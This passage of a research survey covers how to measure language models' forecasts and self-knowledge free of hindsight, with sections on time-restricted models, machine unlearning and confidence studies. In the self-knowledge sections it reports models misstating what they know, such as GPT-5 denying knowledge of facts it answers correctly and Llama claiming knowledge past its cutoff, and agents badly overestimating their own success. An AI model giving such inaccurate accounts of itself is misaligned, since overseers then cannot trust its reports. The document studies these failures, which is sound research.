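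Kelly and colleagues found no such benefit when they used PIT-4B differently. They fed it news articles and used the numbers it computed internally to build share portfolios for 2014 to May 2020. Portfolios from the clean yearly versions did about as well as those from the final version, which had read text from the whole period, and in some comparisons did better. Kelly and colleagues suggest that learning to predict later text changes a model's internal numbers without necessarily making them more useful for predicting returns. But in the DatedGPT test, where PIT-4B rated headlines, the final version did better than the clean ones. Whether hindsight helps seems to depend on how the evaluator gets the prediction from the model.

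### Models of the distant past

The largest clean models have much earlier cutoffs. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1913 or earlier. Neither model can provide a baseline for a recent bill, but both show what can go wrong when researchers try to build a clean one.

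Scans of old books can include newer text, such as library stamps, catalogue entries and introductions by later editors, and some modern documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but their model, talkie, could still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie also predicts that a second world war is unlikely. A model can evidently make a forecast that seems uninformed by later events even when its weights contain some information about them.

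Later training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this kind of feedback makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, took TypewriterLM's example answers only from historical documents.

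To measure how much training on old text reduces a model's ability, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on web pages. The second model did better on standard tests on average, though removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that poorly scanned text and the range of subjects account for some of the rest. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size, answered 50.8% correctly.

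The result also depends on how the evaluator questions the model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test compared the likelihoods they gave to possible answers, but commercial models did far better when the models had to write the answers themselves.

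### What a small clean model can show about a large one

Small clean models perform almost as well as ordinary ones on some tasks. DatedGPT's headline ratings predicted returns almost as well as those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is more than twice as large and was trained on later text. Clean models do worse on harder tasks. DatedGPT's 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of similar size. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between clean and unrestricted models to scale, but their own model is still far smaller and weaker than current frontier models.

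*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its version of ChronoGPT as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy without leakage. This is a reasonable use of a small model. If it can predict something without hindsight, the prediction doesn't require hindsight, and a better model could probably do at least as well. Small models can also serve as controls to correct a large model's average score.

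A lower bound on accuracy doesn't determine which probability the large model would have given. For the bill, a weak model might give 50% because it can't use the details, while a strong one might have given 30% or 70%.

An evaluator can test whether a small model or an older release is a good enough substitute by asking it and the present model the same questions several times each, using questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs. As with any faithful baseline, the two models' forecasts on each question should differ by no more than the present model's forecasts differ between runs.

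Suppose the substitute's forecasts are on average 2 points lower than the present model's, but the average absolute difference is 15 points. The evaluator could add 2 points to each forecast and use the results to estimate the present model's mean forecast on similar questions. The substitute's forecast for the bill would still typically be off by about 15 points. A more elaborate adjustment might reduce that error, but it would have to work on older questions as well as the newer test questions, and for the older ones the present model's forecasts made without knowing the outcome are unavailable.

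### Recorded forecasts

No earlier version is needed if the present model made a forecast before the event and someone stored it. Paleka and colleagues call testing on unresolved questions the gold standard.

If nobody stored a forecast, the evaluator can at best recompute it after the event, which requires the same weights and the complete original prompt. The weights may still be available, especially if the developer published them, as He and colleagues did. The prompt is harder to reconstruct if the model had searched the web, since pages and search rankings change.

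Statistical agencies often revise old figures. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) points out that many forecasting tests use data downloaded today as though a forecaster had seen the same numbers at the time. An archive called ALFRED keeps the earlier versions of economic data, but earlier versions of company accounts are often harder to trace. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which restated several years of earnings and whose original figures are now missing from many databases.

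A useful record of a forecast therefore includes:

- the full prompt, with any standing instructions and the exact wording of the question and its resolution rules
- the exact model version, its settings and the tools it could use
- every page and figure the model retrieved, saved as it appeared then
- every answer, not only the average, with the time of each

The settings matter because a later rerun may not match the original run, as Zhang and Stadie found with archived ForecastBench questions. The separate answers show how much the model's forecasts varied.

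Other people also need a reason to believe a forecast's date. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) fixed its statistical forecasts before collecting each of six rounds of outcomes but did not register them with an outside body, so readers have to take the order of events on trust. Depositing the forecasts in a public registry before the event would avoid this. If the forecasts must stay private, the evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the file.

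A record covers only the questions somebody thought to ask and the models available at the time. An evaluator who expects to need baselines for future models can keep a list of open questions and ask each new model all of them on the day it is released.

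## Can unlearning recover the model that never saw the outcome?

If nobody recorded a forecast and no earlier version of the model is a good enough substitute, an evaluator can try machine unlearning. Here, this means changing the present model, with weights w, so that it behaves like the model with weights w′, whose training text never revealed the outcome. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for other purposes, such as meeting requests to delete personal data or removing copyrighted books from a model.

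### Matching a retrained model

The standard for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the text to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim to match this reference. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as retraining, and approximate unlearning must come within a stated distance of that distribution. The distance can be measured on the models' weights or only on their answers.

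Many methods called unlearning train a model to refuse certain questions, give vague answers, or replace one fact with another. These methods suppress an output without necessarily removing the influence of the text behind it. That may be enough for a company that only wants to keep private data out of its model's answers, but not for a forecast. In the bill example, a model that refuses to answer or states that the bill failed no longer reveals the outcome, but neither response is the 70% that the retrained reference would give.

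Some benchmark scores reward suppression anyway. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) compared several methods on MUSE, a benchmark where a model has to forget some BBC news articles and remember others. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

| Method | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 38.1 | 46.2 |
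| UCD | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on kept articles | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forgotten text less likely, and negative preference optimization is a gentler version. The retrained model scored 38.1 on the forgotten articles without having trained on them, presumably because other knowledge and sensible guesses are enough to partly answer the questions. Gradient ascent's score of zero is therefore much further from the reference than UCD's 36.4, although the benchmark counts zero as perfect because it treats lower scores on these articles as better.

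### Shifting the scores with two small models

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a method designed for backtests that leaves the large model's weights unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Train one small model further on text to be forgotten, such as news from after 2010, and another on text to be kept, such as earlier news.
2. Give the same prompt to the large model and both small ones. Each assigns a score to every possible next token.
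3. Subtract the "forget" model's scores from the "keep" model's, multiply the differences by a strength α, and add them to the large model's scores.
4. Convert the new scores into probabilities, choose a token, and repeat for the next one.

For each token, the calculation is

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep score − forget score).

A token's score stays the same if both small models give it the same probability, and falls if training on the later text made it much more likely. A second version blocks the k tokens that score highest in the "forget" model relative to the "keep" model.

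Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the bill will pass. Its score for "yes" is 2.0 higher than its score for "no", which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The same gap is 1.5 in the "forget" model and 0.2 in the "keep" model, so the small-model difference is 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3. The forecast then depends on α:

| Strength α | Adjusted gap between "yes" and "no" | Probability of "yes" |
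|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues' UCD is nearly the same method, and they show that it gives exactly the right answer when, for every token, the difference between the two small models is a fixed multiple, m, of the difference between the large model and its retrained version. The right strength, α, is then 1/m. If the retrained model would have given the bill a probability of 0.67, the true difference is −1.3, the same as the small models' difference, so m is 1 and α should be 1. If it would have given 0.79, the true difference is −0.65, so m is 2 and α should be 0.5. The evaluator sees the same scores in both cases, so they can't tell which strength is right. The multiple may also vary between questions, and then no single strength works for all of them.

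On benchmarks, researchers can choose the strength of the adjustment by comparing the results with those of a retrained model. Merchant and Levy tried values from 0.5 to 1.5 and kept the one that came closest to the retrained model. When they replaced the small language models with tables of three-word sequences, they tried values from 5 to 30. An evaluator with a frontier model has no retrained version to compare with. They can use questions that resolved after the model's cutoff to check whether the adjustment distorts forecasts that never needed it, but not to determine how much adjustment a known outcome requires.

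Merchant and Levy warn that if the small models tend to format answers differently from the large model, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the forgotten text. Reading the scores for "yes" and "no" is therefore probably safer than adjusting a written forecast token by token. The method also needs the large model's token scores, which rules out many commercial models. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside one with 27 billion adds about 30% to the computation.

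In a position paper, Yoon and colleagues classify such adjustments as external filters because the knowledge stays in the weights. That matters when the law requires data to be deleted, but an evaluator who only needs the forecast could accept a filter if its answers matched the retrained model's on each question.

### Tests on facts, mergers and share portfolios

None of Merchant and Levy's tests compared a model's forecasts with those of a version of the same model that never saw the outcome. Their 2025 paper compared a model's answers with those of a retrained model on the MUSE benchmark, but the questions were about news articles.

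Their merger test comes closer to forecasting. From 294 large US deals, they selected 41 that Google's Gemma 3 27B usually recalled but the 4-billion-parameter version usually did not. They split these into two sets and applied the method to one set at a time. They dated each prompt to the end of the year before the deal and asked which two or three companies the buyer might consider acquiring. With the method applied, the model named the actual targets significantly less often. Its score on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, barely changed with the α version at a strength of 2, from 77.9% to 77.6%, but fell to 75.1% with the version that blocks tokens.

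This shows that the method can reduce recall without much general damage. But some acquisitions are foreseeable, so a clean model would also have named some of the targets. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether the adjusted model named too many or too few.

In the other financial test, Gemma chose shares for a portfolio. The "forget" model had trained on 2014–2016 reports about two airlines, and the "keep" model on reports from 2022–2024. The adjustment changed the choice of airlines as intended, but it reduced the influence of outdated reputations rather than the influence of hindsight.

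A later paper, *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026), added tests on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Over a broad range of settings, it found no statistically significant difference between the adjusted models and retrained ones on a measure of whether a method forgets too much or too little. The best strength was about 1.5 on both TOFU and MUSE. In the bill example, that strength would give 0.51, which is much too low if the retrained model gave 0.67. Merchant and Levy describe the same danger for a recession that people at the time considered 20% likely. A model that had forgotten too much would give it less than 20%.

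They also changed how they trained the small models for TOFU. They trained one on both the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept, and the other on only the material to be kept. Had they trained the first on the much smaller "forget" set alone, the models would also have differed greatly in how much training they received, which would have obscured the effect of the forgotten facts. An evaluator trying to remove only the outcome should likewise use two texts that differ as little as possible in anything else. Yearly models such as those in *DatedGPT* might provide a ready-made pair, though they would differ in all the news between their cutoffs.

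*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces FinCAD, a method that avoids training small models. FinCAD runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for a trading decision, while the other omits the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. FinCAD subtracts a multiple of the second set of scores from the first. It subtracts more when the model is more confident about what a company's shares did after the decision date than it is for the same company on other dates. This comparison is meant to avoid penalizing a general belief that the company is strong.

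FinCAD lowered Qwen2.5-14B's simulated returns on five large companies' shares in 2010–2020 by an average of 45.4%. It had little effect on returns in 2025, after the model's cutoff. Across eleven models, it raised the average correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding company names lowered the correlation to 0.547, and a stronger instruction not to look ahead lowered it to 0.482.

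These results don't show that the lower returns are the right ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare individual decisions with what the model would have decided without knowing the outcome. The small changes in 2025 are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the method was mostly inactive that year. For another model, Phi-4-14B, its strength was zero on every trading day in 2025, so the results had to be identical with and without it.

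A researcher could test this more directly by applying an unlearning method to the copy trained on the planted outcomes in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, then comparing its forecast on each question with that of the copy trained without them. This would show both the average error and whether the same unlearning strength works for every question.

### Market forecasters retrained without a year

Such comparisons are already possible with smaller forecasting models, which can be retrained quickly. In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) trained 3,200 pairs of models to rank about 480 US companies by how much their share prices would fluctuate over the next five trading days. In each pair, one model trained on all the data and the other on the same data with a portion removed, usually a calendar year. Retraining took 3–18 minutes. These models process numerical time series, so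 they don't show how well any unlearning method would work on a language model.

Forgetting a period shouldn't make a model unable to predict it. Ye measured accuracy by the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. In one setup, a model trained on 2018–2022 scored 0.55 on 2020, the year of the Covid-19 market crisis. The model retrained without 2020 still scored 0.51, because it could learn most of what it needed from other years.

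One method in the study, TS-Unlearn, pushes a model's forecasts for the deleted period towards random noise. At stronger settings, the model's score on 2020 approached zero, compared with 0.51 for the retrained model. Its score on 2024, a later test year, also fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

Successful forgetting can improve later forecasts. Ye focused on three model designs that consistently beat a standard statistical benchmark. Retraining them without 2020 data improved the forecasts of all three in each of the four test years. An evaluator therefore can't judge an unlearning method by whether accuracy falls or by how much.

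Ye instead measured how far each method moved the original model's error on the deleted data towards the retrained model's error:

closure = (error after unlearning − original error) / (retrained error − original error)

A closure of 0 means no movement, 1 means the same average error as the retrained model, and anything above 1 means an overshoot. Ye tested four methods on each of the three designs, with 2020 as the deleted year. Of the twelve combinations, only the TSMixer design with the "hinge" method stayed near 1 in all four training periods, with closures from 0.74 to 1.18.

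Even that success was partly luck. The hinge method penalizes the model when its error on the deleted data falls below a fixed threshold. For TSMixer with 2020 deleted, that threshold lay between the original model's error and the retrained model's. The method overshot on a second design, with closures of 1.12 to 1.36, and fell short on a third, at 0.44 to 0.79. For quieter years, the threshold was above the retrained model's error, so the method would have overshot there too. Ye could tell which combination worked only by comparing the results with retrained models.

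Closure also compares average errors, so a value of 1 doesn't guarantee a faithful baseline.

Individual errors reveal little about whether a model has seen the deleted data. Across Ye's comparisons, the original model had a smaller error than its retrained counterpart on at most 69% of the deleted examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A test can also show no difference because the original model had memorized little, in which case even a perfectly retrained model looks much like the original.

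In *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the retrained model's forecasts directly. They build a simpler predictor from the kept data, then correct for how such a predictor usually differs from a fully trained model. They use the estimates as new training targets for the examples to be forgotten. They report that this matches retraining more closely than the other efficient methods they tested. Estimating each of the retrained model's forecasts is at least the right goal, but they too tested their method on time-series models rather than language models.

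### Forgotten facts that come back

A language model that seems to have forgotten a fact can recover it after a little further training, even on text that doesn't contain the fact. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained it to forget ten of those authors, then tested whether it could still name an author from a birthplace and date of birth.

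After unlearning, the researchers trained the model a little further on one of two sets of questions. The first asked about the forgotten authors but not for their names. The second asked for names in the same form as the test questions, but only about other authors. The second set restored the forgotten names more effectively, although it contained none of them. With one unlearning method, it restored them completely.

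The names seem to have returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the names less. Training on other authors restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues unlearned using many rewordings of the questions to be forgotten, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps.

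This matters for forecasting because evaluators may train a model further after unlearning, for example to make it give probabilities in a consistent format. They would naturally train it on other resolved questions, such as "Will the Senate pass the water bill by June?" These have the same form as the question whose outcome the model is supposed to have forgotten, so training on them could restore its knowledge of that outcome. None of these studies tested forecasting questions, but an evaluator should check the unlearned model again after any such training.

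A model can work out a forgotten fact from what it has just learned, so the fact's return doesn't always prove that unlearning failed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store networks of facts, found that even a model retrained without certain facts recovered some of them after further training. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with a retrained model that has received the same extra training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearning with retraining in a language model, using further training on the forgotten facts themselves. Models treated with standard unlearning methods regained the facts quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining.

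Rewording a question can also recover a supposedly forgotten fact. In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues cite studies that did this with paraphrases, translations and mixed questions. A forecasting question is a kind of rewording. For example, a model may have trained on reports that a bill passed on Tuesday, while the evaluator asks how likely the bill is to pass. An unlearning method that stops the model from stating that the bill passed may still let the outcome influence the probability it gives.

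Not every method fails this way. Merchant and Levy trained a large model to imitate its own adjusted answers, which moved the adjustment into its weights. On a test that checks whether any of many repeated attempts reveals a forgotten fact, this version did as well as a retrained model. That is encouraging, but the test detects correct answers about invented authors, not small shifts in a probability.

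### Forgetting the vote but remembering the law

Later facts can also reveal an outcome. If unlearning removes what a model learned from every report of the vote, but not from a July article on how the new law is working, the model can still infer that the bill passed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes earlier studies in which erased facts persisted through logical connections and paraphrases. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) requires that a forgotten fact be unrecoverable through chains of reasoning as well as direct questions.

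Even reports of the same event can be hard to remove together. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), researchers made language models forget one training example and then asked them questions based on similar ones. In all but one case, the models still answered better than they had before learning any of this material. In the remaining case, the method damaged the model's ability to answer such questions at all. A vote covered by hundreds of articles presents the same problem on a larger scale.

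A fact that remains after unlearning can shift a forecast even if the model can't deduce the outcome from it. Suppose that without hindsight, the model would give a bill a 70% chance of passing, or odds of 7 to 3. Unlearning removes the result of the vote but leaves the fact that a minister resigned in June, which was four times as likely if the bill passed as if it failed. That fact raises the odds to 28 to 3, or about 90%. The model's answers may never mention the vote, and direct questions may not reveal any trace of it, but the forecast is still about 20 points too high.

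Retraining has the same problem if the evaluator removes too little text. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) gives the example of a lender that removes applicants' exact location and retrains its loan-default model, but leaves in the distance to work, which depends on location. Moving house can therefore still change the prediction. The paper's tests covered tabular data and images, not language models. In the bill example, a model retrained on text that still included the minister's resignation would also give 90%. An unlearning method could match that model perfectly and still fail to recover the forecast the evaluator wants.

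Ye faced a similar choice when deleting a year of market data. Removing only the examples whose targets fell in 2020 left others that used 2020 prices as inputs. Removing those as well meant deleting about 25% more examples, and it reduced the measured effect of memorization in one design from 0.527 to 0.375. Deciding what to delete is harder with text, because articles written years later can still mention the consequences of a vote.

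Unlearning for forecasting should remove the consequences of the outcome but keep its causes, so removing everything that points to the outcome would also be wrong. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes "deep unlearning" as making a fact impossible to infer from what the model still knows, which involves finding the facts that support it and cutting some of those connections. That is appropriate for hiding a secret, but a forecaster is supposed to infer the likely result from the evidence available beforehand. For example, if the governing parties announced on Sunday that they had enough votes, the model should keep that fact even though it makes passage almost certain.

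What counts as hindsight also depends on the forecast date. The bill's passage in May is hindsight for a forecast made on the Monday before the vote, but ordinary background for a June forecast about whether a court will strike the law down. Ding and colleagues argue that permanent unlearning isn't designed for this, because a backtest needs the model to set aside different knowledge for different dates. With permanent unlearning, a backtest covering fifty forecast dates could require fifty altered models. A prompt can change the date easily, but *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found such instructions unreliable. Merchant and Levy's method could use the same large model for every date, but each date would still require suitable small models and a way to check the strength.

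## How does the choice of baseline change what we conclude about self-knowledge?

Tests of self-knowledge depend on the baseline even more than tests of forecasting do, because the model's earlier view of itself is what the evaluator wants to measure. Three questions need such a baseline:

- Did the model know the answer? The evaluator compares what the model claims to know with what it gets right.
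- Did it expect to succeed? The evaluator compares its confidence with the result of a task, such as whether a bug fix passed its tests.
- Can it say how it would have answered under other conditions, for example without a hint in the prompt?

Evaluators can record the model's prediction before the result exists, rerun the model on a prompt without the result, or ask the model afterwards what it would have predicted.

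### How hindsight can look like self-knowledge

Suppose a model assigns a 0.6 probability of success to each of ten tasks, then succeeds at six. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. If nobody recorded those predictions, the evaluator might ask the model afterwards how confident it would have been. If it answers 0.8 for the tasks it completed and 0.3 for the ones it failed, its score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.06.

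| | Stated beforehand | Reconstructed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six successes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Confidence on the four failures | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mean confidence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Before the tasks, the model's confidence did not distinguish its future successes from its failures at all. An evaluator who had only the reconstruction would conclude that it distinguished them perfectly. The mean confidence would not reveal the error, because the original and reconstructed confidences both average 0.6, which matches the true success rate.

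A score of 0.24 does not necessarily show poor self-knowledge. If every task really had a 60% chance of success, then 0.6 was the best possible forecast for each one, and 0.24 was the best score the model could expect. The evaluator can check this by running each task several times. If the model always completes some tasks and never completes others, the outcomes were predictable and the model failed to predict them.

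### Knowing an answer and claiming to know it

An evaluator might hope to clean up a backtest by keeping only the questions whose outcomes the model says it doesn't know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests this idea with FinDendro, a benchmark from October 2026. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Each fact has four prompts, which the researchers send separately:

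- **Value:** the model picks one of four candidate values, or says whether the Fed raised, lowered or kept its rate.
- **Recall:** each candidate appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that doesn't know.
- **Predict:** the options are paired in the same way, but the question asks for a prediction.
- **Dated predict:** the prompt also tells the model to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

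Some facts are easy to guess. For 47% of the numerical facts, choosing the candidate closest to the previous month's value gives the right answer, so the researchers exclude these facts when they measure knowledge. The Fed kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they average accuracy across the three possible decisions, and a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

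| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns are not quite comparable, because accuracy covers the controlled facts and claims cover all 2,226. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. A model that knew 67% of the facts and guessed the rest would score about 76%, so GPT-5 probably knows about two-thirds of them, still far more than it claims. The same correction suggests that Llama knows about 22%, less than half of what it claims.

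Splitting the controlled facts by date gives the clearest evidence against GPT-5's denials. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from before its knowledge runs out, but answered 75% of those correctly. It denied knowing any of the later facts, and answered 33% of them correctly. The later facts show how well GPT-5 does when it is guessing, and it does far better on the earlier facts it denied knowing. A backtest that kept only those earlier facts would still have a great deal of leakage.

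It is less clear that GPT-5 is wrong about what it knows. When asked for Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, it said it didn't know, but it chose the correct answer, $55.51, from four options. Across questions about share prices, it chose correctly 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. Picking a price from four options is easier than recalling it, so a cautious model might reasonably decline to say "I know". Asking for a probability instead of a yes-or-no claim would help distinguish caution from poor self-knowledge.

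Adding a past date to the predict prompt cut GPT-5's claims of knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Denying knowledge of the outcome arguably follows the instruction, so the drop in claims is not a false report. But a model that really answered as of that date would also have got more answers wrong. GPT-4o's claims fell from 33% to 4% and Llama's from 63% to zero, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

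FinDendro's undated answers are fresh runs, so the evaluator can compare GPT-5's claims with its behaviour directly. Under the dated prompt, GPT-5 has to reconstruct what it would have predicted had it never learned the figures, and there is no record of that prediction to check against.

### When knowledge ends and when claims end

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* also estimates when each model's knowledge ends and when its claims of knowledge end. The first date is the last quarter when accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 level. The second is the last quarter when the model claims knowledge more than half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

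| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

For seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen, Llama continued to generate claims that it knew figures. The corresponding gap for GPT-4o is one quarter in the table but six with a lower threshold, so that estimate depends heavily on the threshold.

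The paper suggests using such measured dates, with a safety margin, to set the earliest start date for a backtest. But Llama may be unable to pick out an exchange rate from 2022 and still be able to name the winner of an election that year.

Eleven point-in-time models, from the TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT families, were little help in working out what GPT-5 would have guessed, even though their training text ends on a known date. They often chose the first option regardless of the question, so the researchers compared the likelihoods the models gave to the candidate values instead. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after every cutoff, with no significant differences, so the models couldn't answer even when their training text covered the period.

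### Confidence before and after an attempt

Most studies that compare a model's confidence "before" and "after" a task measure it before and after the attempt, and the model has not seen the result either time. A change in confidence between the two measurements is therefore not hindsight.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A fresh agent running the same model made the estimate beforehand. It saw the task and could read the code but not change or run it. Another fresh agent, which also saw the finished fix, made the estimate afterwards. Both estimates are therefore reruns, and neither agent knew whether the fix had passed.

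| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Always predicting each model's actual success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any of these estimates. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing the fix (AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64) than after (0.58, 0.51 and 0.55), though the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent raised its estimate from 45% to 82% after seeing a fix that turned out to fail.

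Before the work began, Opus's mean estimate was 37 points too high. When a fresh copy read the agent's progress three-quarters of the way through, the estimate was 17%, which was 10 points too low. The evaluator could learn little from this drop, because confidence fell on both successful and unsuccessful tasks.

A better Brier score doesn't always mean better self-knowledge. Telling the GPT reviewer to look for bugs improved its score from 0.40 to 0.31, but lowered its confidence by about the same amount on fixes that passed and fixes that failed, so it was no better at telling them apart.

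In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) recorded models' confidence as the work went on. In one experiment, a model received nine offers of programming work in a row, each worth $1 if it succeeded and costing $1 if it failed. It stated its confidence that it would succeed before accepting or declining each one, and the results of accepted jobs stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them, but every model's average confidence was still above 50% at the ninth offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn to accept only about half the jobs. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports a related finding by Cash and colleagues that models, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did.

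In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 longer programming tasks and recorded a new estimate from the model doing the work after every step, and again after it submitted its answer. The final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten models.

Answering a question seems to improve a model's estimate of its chances of success more than reviewing a bug fix does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, on 1,800 samples in each subject area. The estimates made after answering were usually a little better, with the largest gains in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is.

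A reasoning model may solve a problem before stating its confidence, which makes it difficult to test the confidence it had beforehand. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their short tasks by turning reasoning off. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) explains that confidence stated before answering reflects whether the model knows the answer, while confidence stated afterwards can reflect its ability to check one. In that study, confidence stated before answering was essentially unrelated to accuracy until the models were trained on it.

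Newer models remain overconfident even when they estimate their chances before starting a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they took any action, how likely they were to complete command-line tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 41.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that rewarding an agent for accurate confidence taught it to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent foresaw a particular failure therefore needs its confidence in that attempt rather than its average confidence in the task.

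The studies above record or rerun the estimate. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, also asked models to reconstruct it. They asked 20 models whether they could answer a question without a helpful passage. On five of their six benchmarks, when a model had answered correctly with the extra information, they also told it so and asked whether it could have succeeded without that information. The results were broadly similar for both kinds of judgement. Models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard, and their confidence was a poor guide to their own particular strengths. Because they asked for reconstructions only after successes, the study can't show whether models lower their stated confidence after a failure, as in the ten-task example.

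### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model correctly predicts that it will fail a hard task, it may only know that the task is hard for models in general. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a model should describe itself better than another model with the same information can.

The best-known test is in *Looking Inward*, where Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether it would favour the short-term option. The model made this prediction before seeing any answer. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation and used the actual answer to check the prediction.

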